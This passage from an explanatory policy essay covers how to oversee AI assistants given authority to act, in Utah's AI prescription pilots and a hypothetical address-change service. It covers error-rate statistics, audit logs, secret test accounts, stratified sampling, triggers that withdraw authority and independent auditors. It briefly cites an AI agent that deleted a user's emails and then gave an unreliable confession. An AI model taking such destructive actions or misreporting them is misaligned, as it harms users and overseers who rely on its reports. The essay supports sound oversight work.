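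The liability terms are stricter than those of most government assistants. Nolla cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Companies in the prescribing pilots must carry insurance that covers AI or be able to pay claims themselves, and every prescription is issued under a licensed physician's name. New York City, by contrast, used a notice on its chatbot to tell business owners not to rely on the chatbot. A department could follow Utah's example without a new law by promising not to disclaim responsibility for what its assistant files.

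But Utah can relax only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval. The federal regulator has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewals pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A department piloting an assistant similarly can't relax the rules of registers it doesn't run, so it should get each registry's agreement in writing.

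### What 100 and 500 cases can show

Even if physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the AI's error rate could still be above zero. A system that is wrong once in 200 cases will often get through 100 without a mistake.

If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly use the 95% upper bound, which is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small error rates, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It is about 3% after 100 cases without an error and 0.6% after 500. A system that made errors in more than 3% of cases would make at least one in the first 100 at least 95% of the time.

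An upper bound of 0.6% on the error rate might be reassuring for acne cream, but at that rate a service that handles a million address changes a year would record 6,000 wrong addresses. To show a rate below 0.1%, a department needs about 3,000 cases without an error. Checking them at two minutes each would take 100 hours, which a national service can easily staff.

Clinicians will probably disagree with some of the AI's recommendations. Nolla reports that they agreed with more than 96% in earlier cases. At exactly 96%, the chance of no disagreements in 100 cases is less than 2%, and the most likely number is four. If all four turned out to be errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 9%. Somebody has to decide whether each disagreement is an error, since two good dermatologists may prefer different creams. If the company's staff decide after they know what the benchmark requires,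 they may be tempted to classify too many errors as differences of opinion.

Weekly samples are weaker still. If 1% of prescriptions contain an error, a sample of 50 has about a 39% chance of including one. After four such samples, the chance is about 87%, but by then the system has been making the mistake for a month. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, about ten contain errors, and finding one doesn't correct the rest. Reviewers therefore need to search for similar cases as soon as they find the first.

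### Why the real protection is smaller

The arithmetic assumes that every case is a random draw from the same pool. In practice, an assistant may handle most people correctly but fail a small group every time. If a group makes up 5% of the first 500 people, reviewers see only 25 of its members. Even if all 25 cases were correct, the upper bound on the error rate for that group would be about 11%. A group that makes up 0.1% of users might not appear at all. Utah's change to 250 prescriptions per medication group partly addresses this problem, but patients within a medication group also differ, for example in age or in the other drugs they take.

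Software errors tend to cluster because the same fault affects every case that meets its conditions. The faulty divorce portal accepted applications too early only if they were made on one particular date, so a sample from the rest of the year would have shown no errors. Early users may also be unusual, since people who volunteer for an AI service in its first week are probably more confident with technology than those who join once it is standard.

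Five hundred good decisions by one version of a model are only indirect evidence about how the next version will behave. A new instruction or a change to a database can alter behaviour as much as a model update can. The operator should rerun its tests after every such change and return to closer review if the change could affect what the assistant files.

Reviewers also miss errors. If they notice a share *s* of them, the upper bound on the AI's error rate after *n* apparently clean cases is about 3/(*s* × *n*). After 100 such cases, physicians who catch 80% of errors could rule out only rates above 3.75%, and physicians who catch half could rule out only rates above 6%. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may also be inclined to accept it, just as users approve confirmations without reading them. Operators can measure both problems by planting known errors and by asking some reviewers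 to decide before they see the AI's answer.

Finally, a decision can look right when it is made and turn out badly. Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients may reveal that a treatment isn't working. An official who reviews a change of address the next morning can check that it matches the request, but won't know whether the next parking penalty will reach the driver.

### Staged authority for address changes

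Suppose a department wants its assistant to change addresses on driving licences and vehicle log books. In the first stage, an official would approve each change after the citizen confirms it. In the second, the assistant would submit confirmed changes itself, and an official would check every one by the next working day. Later, officials would check only a sample.

Checking after submission suits a change of address because correcting it is free and the harm usually takes weeks to appear. It doesn't suit paying a parking penalty, which closes the case at once, so a review the next morning couldn't reverse the driver's loss. The department should keep approving such acts in advance or hold them until someone has checked them. Similarly, Utah's office is less willing to test an AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

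The department should also require clean changes across different kinds of case, as Utah now does with medicines. It might require 300 for people with one car, 300 for people with several vehicles and 300 for students with two addresses. Some groups will take months to reach 300. The assistant can start acting alone for the common groups while officials continue to approve changes for the rest.

#### What the audit log should record

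An auditor needs enough information to reconstruct a transaction without asking the assistant what happened. Doctronic has promised to log "every decision point", but a language model's own account of why it acted, such as the confession of the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, is weak evidence. The log should therefore mainly record what the assistant received and did. The table applies this to Megan, the driver who moved house.

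| Field | What it contains | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Megan's own words and the assistant's questions | Whether it misunderstood her |
| Authority | Her sign-in and any delegated credential, with its limits | Whether she had permitted the act |
| Evidence | The records and guidance it read, with dates | Whether it used an outdated fact or rule |
| Software | Versions of the model, instructions and tools | Which other cases a fault may have affected |
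| Confirmation | The screen as Megan saw it, and her reply | Whether she approved the right change |
| Submission | The exact command, and the register's response | Whether the register matches what she approved |
| Aftermath | Complaints, corrections and returned post | Whether an apparently correct change went wrong |

Such a log could help anyone trying to find Megan, including a violent former partner with a friend in the department. Reviewers should see her address only when they need it, and the system should record each time someone views it. The system should also send a copy of each log entry to a separate body immediately, so that the operator can't quietly edit the log after a complaint.

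#### Test accounts

A test account belongs to an invented citizen whose correct result the department already knows. One could be a student whose permanent address hasn't changed, so they need no new licence. Another might own two cars and need two log books updated. A third might have moved abroad, so the licence service can't accept the new address. The department can run hundreds of these accounts every night and after every update. The software that submits changes must recognise test accounts and send their changes to a copy of the register, but nothing in the conversation should reveal to the assistant that it is being tested.

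Test accounts can cover rare cases that a sample would miss, but only those somebody has thought of, so each error found in real use should become a new test. Utah asks companies that use generative AI to submit test cases from their own attempts to make it fail, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. These cases help find weaknesses before launch, but the company that chose them already knows the answers. A department's test accounts, unlike public benchmarks, should stay secret from the supplier.

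#### Sampling the serious cases more heavily

Suppose the assistant files 10,000 changes a month and officials have time to check 500. About 100 changes are for people whose address the state must keep confidential, perhaps because of past violence, and nobody can undo a disclosure. Another 900 involve a vehicle with an unpaid penalty, where a missed letter could lead to a visit from bailiffs. A simple random sample of 500 would include only about five of the confidential cases. Instead, the officials should check all 100, along with 250 of the 900 and 150 of the remaining 9,000.

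They must then correct for this when they estimate the overall error rate. Suppose they find no errors in the confidential cases, two in the 250 cases sampled from the 900, and six in the 150 sampled from the 9,000 routine cases. Scaled up, that is about seven errors in the 900 and 360 in the 9,000, which gives an estimated rate of about 3.7% for the whole service. Dividing the eight errors found by the 500 checks would give 1.6%, less than half that rate.

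#### Complaints and reversals

Complaint and reversal rates cover every transaction, not just a sample, and they include problems that reviewers can't see, but they miss any mistake the citizen hasn't noticed. A low complaint rate may also mean that complaining is difficult, so the department should compare the assistant with its ordinary online form. If people correct 0.4% of addresses within 90 days of using the form but 0.9% within 90 days of using the assistant, something is probably wrong with the assistant. Some extra reversals may be harmless, though, because people will change their minds more readily if the assistant makes it easy.

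### Triggers that withdraw authority

The department should decide in advance what would make it take authority back, because officials who have just announced a successful launch may find reasons to wait. The table lists some possible triggers for the address service.

| What happens | What the assistant loses |
|---|---|
| It discloses or wrongly changes one confidential address | All access to confidential addresses, until an investigation ends |
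| It fails a test account that it used to pass | The power to submit that kind of change |
| Reviewers find two errors in a weekly sample of 50 routine changes | The power to submit routine changes without an official's approval |
| People reverse its changes twice as often as those made on the form | The same, unless staff find a harmless reason |
| The log stops working | The power to submit anything |

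The threshold of two errors is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. If the assistant is wrong only once in 1,000 cases, about 5% of weekly samples will contain an error, so a threshold of one would suspend a good assistant two or three times a year. A threshold of two makes false alarms very rare. But if the error rate rises to 1%, only about 9% of weekly samples will reach the threshold, and even at 5%, more than a quarter will fall below it.

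A running total helps detect smaller increases in the error rate. In ten weeks of samples, or 500 cases, the probability of finding three or more errors would be 88% at an error rate of 1%, but only about 1% at a rate of one in 1,000. The department could use both triggers, one for sudden failures and one for gradual decline.

Conventional software should carry out the withdrawal by blocking the command that submits changes. Citizens should still be able to prepare a change and have an official approve it. The department needs enough staff to handle these approvals, or it will be reluctant to use the triggers.

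### Rules in the European Union and Singapore

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. An organisation that uses such a system must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. It must also assign competent people to oversee the system, and must suspend its use if it may present a serious risk. Under the Act, those people should be able to override or stop the system, and should be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much.

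These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act. That list includes deciding who can receive essential public benefits, but an assistant that only files address changes would probably fall outside it. Six months is also too short for address changes. A penalty notice sent to an old address can take longer than that to become a debt, and by the time bailiffs arrive, the record that would explain the mistake may be gone. Keeping the log for two or three years would be safer, with tighter limits on access as it gets older.

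Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to restrict what an agent can access, require human approval for steps such as irreversible actions, introduce agents gradually and monitor them afterwards. It also recommends checking whether human oversight is still effective, which fits the evidence that people stop reading what they approve.

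Neither text specifies how many cases people should check or what error rate is acceptable. That is sensible for rules that cover everything from recruitment to medical devices, but it leaves a department to choose its own figures. Utah wrote the number of cases and the benchmarks into a published agreement, which makes it easier for outsiders to object to them.

### Auditors who work for the operator

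Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, is also on the physician team that oversees its pilot. He told KSL that he would like the service to expand, perhaps to patients as young as 13. Nobody has accused him of reviewing cases unfairly, but someone who hopes a product will grow is a poor choice as the only judge of its safety.

Utah has several partial answers. The physicians risk their licences, and the state approves the benchmarks and checks the most important figures itself. It also plans to have outside evaluators review new proposals. But the office that supervises the pilots must foster innovation as well as protect the public, and the medical board that raised concerns can only advise it.

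The objection is stronger for a government assistant, because the department that runs it may also pay the reviewers and own the log. The AI Act wouldn't necessarily solve this, since it lets the developers of most listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

The department has good reasons to use its own staff for everyday checks. Officials who have handled address changes for years know the exception for students, and they can phone a colleague at the registry when something looks odd. An outside firm would take longer to learn the rules and cost more, particularly while every case needs approval. It would also depend on the department for the log.

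It would be better for officials to review cases while an independent body, such as a national audit office, controls the evidence. That body would choose the weekly sample after the transactions were made, write the secret test accounts and recheck some cases without seeing the officials' verdicts. If officials passed 98 of 100 changes and the independent reviewers passed only 90 of the same 100, the difference would suggest problems with the officials' checks as well as with the assistant.

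The independent body should also be able to block the assistant's submissions temporarily. If the law allows the body only to advise, the department should have to publish any recommendation to suspend the assistant and, if it refuses, explain why. Utah posted both the medical board's letter and its own reply online, so anyone can judge whether having a physician approve every renewal was a good enough reason to continue the pilot.
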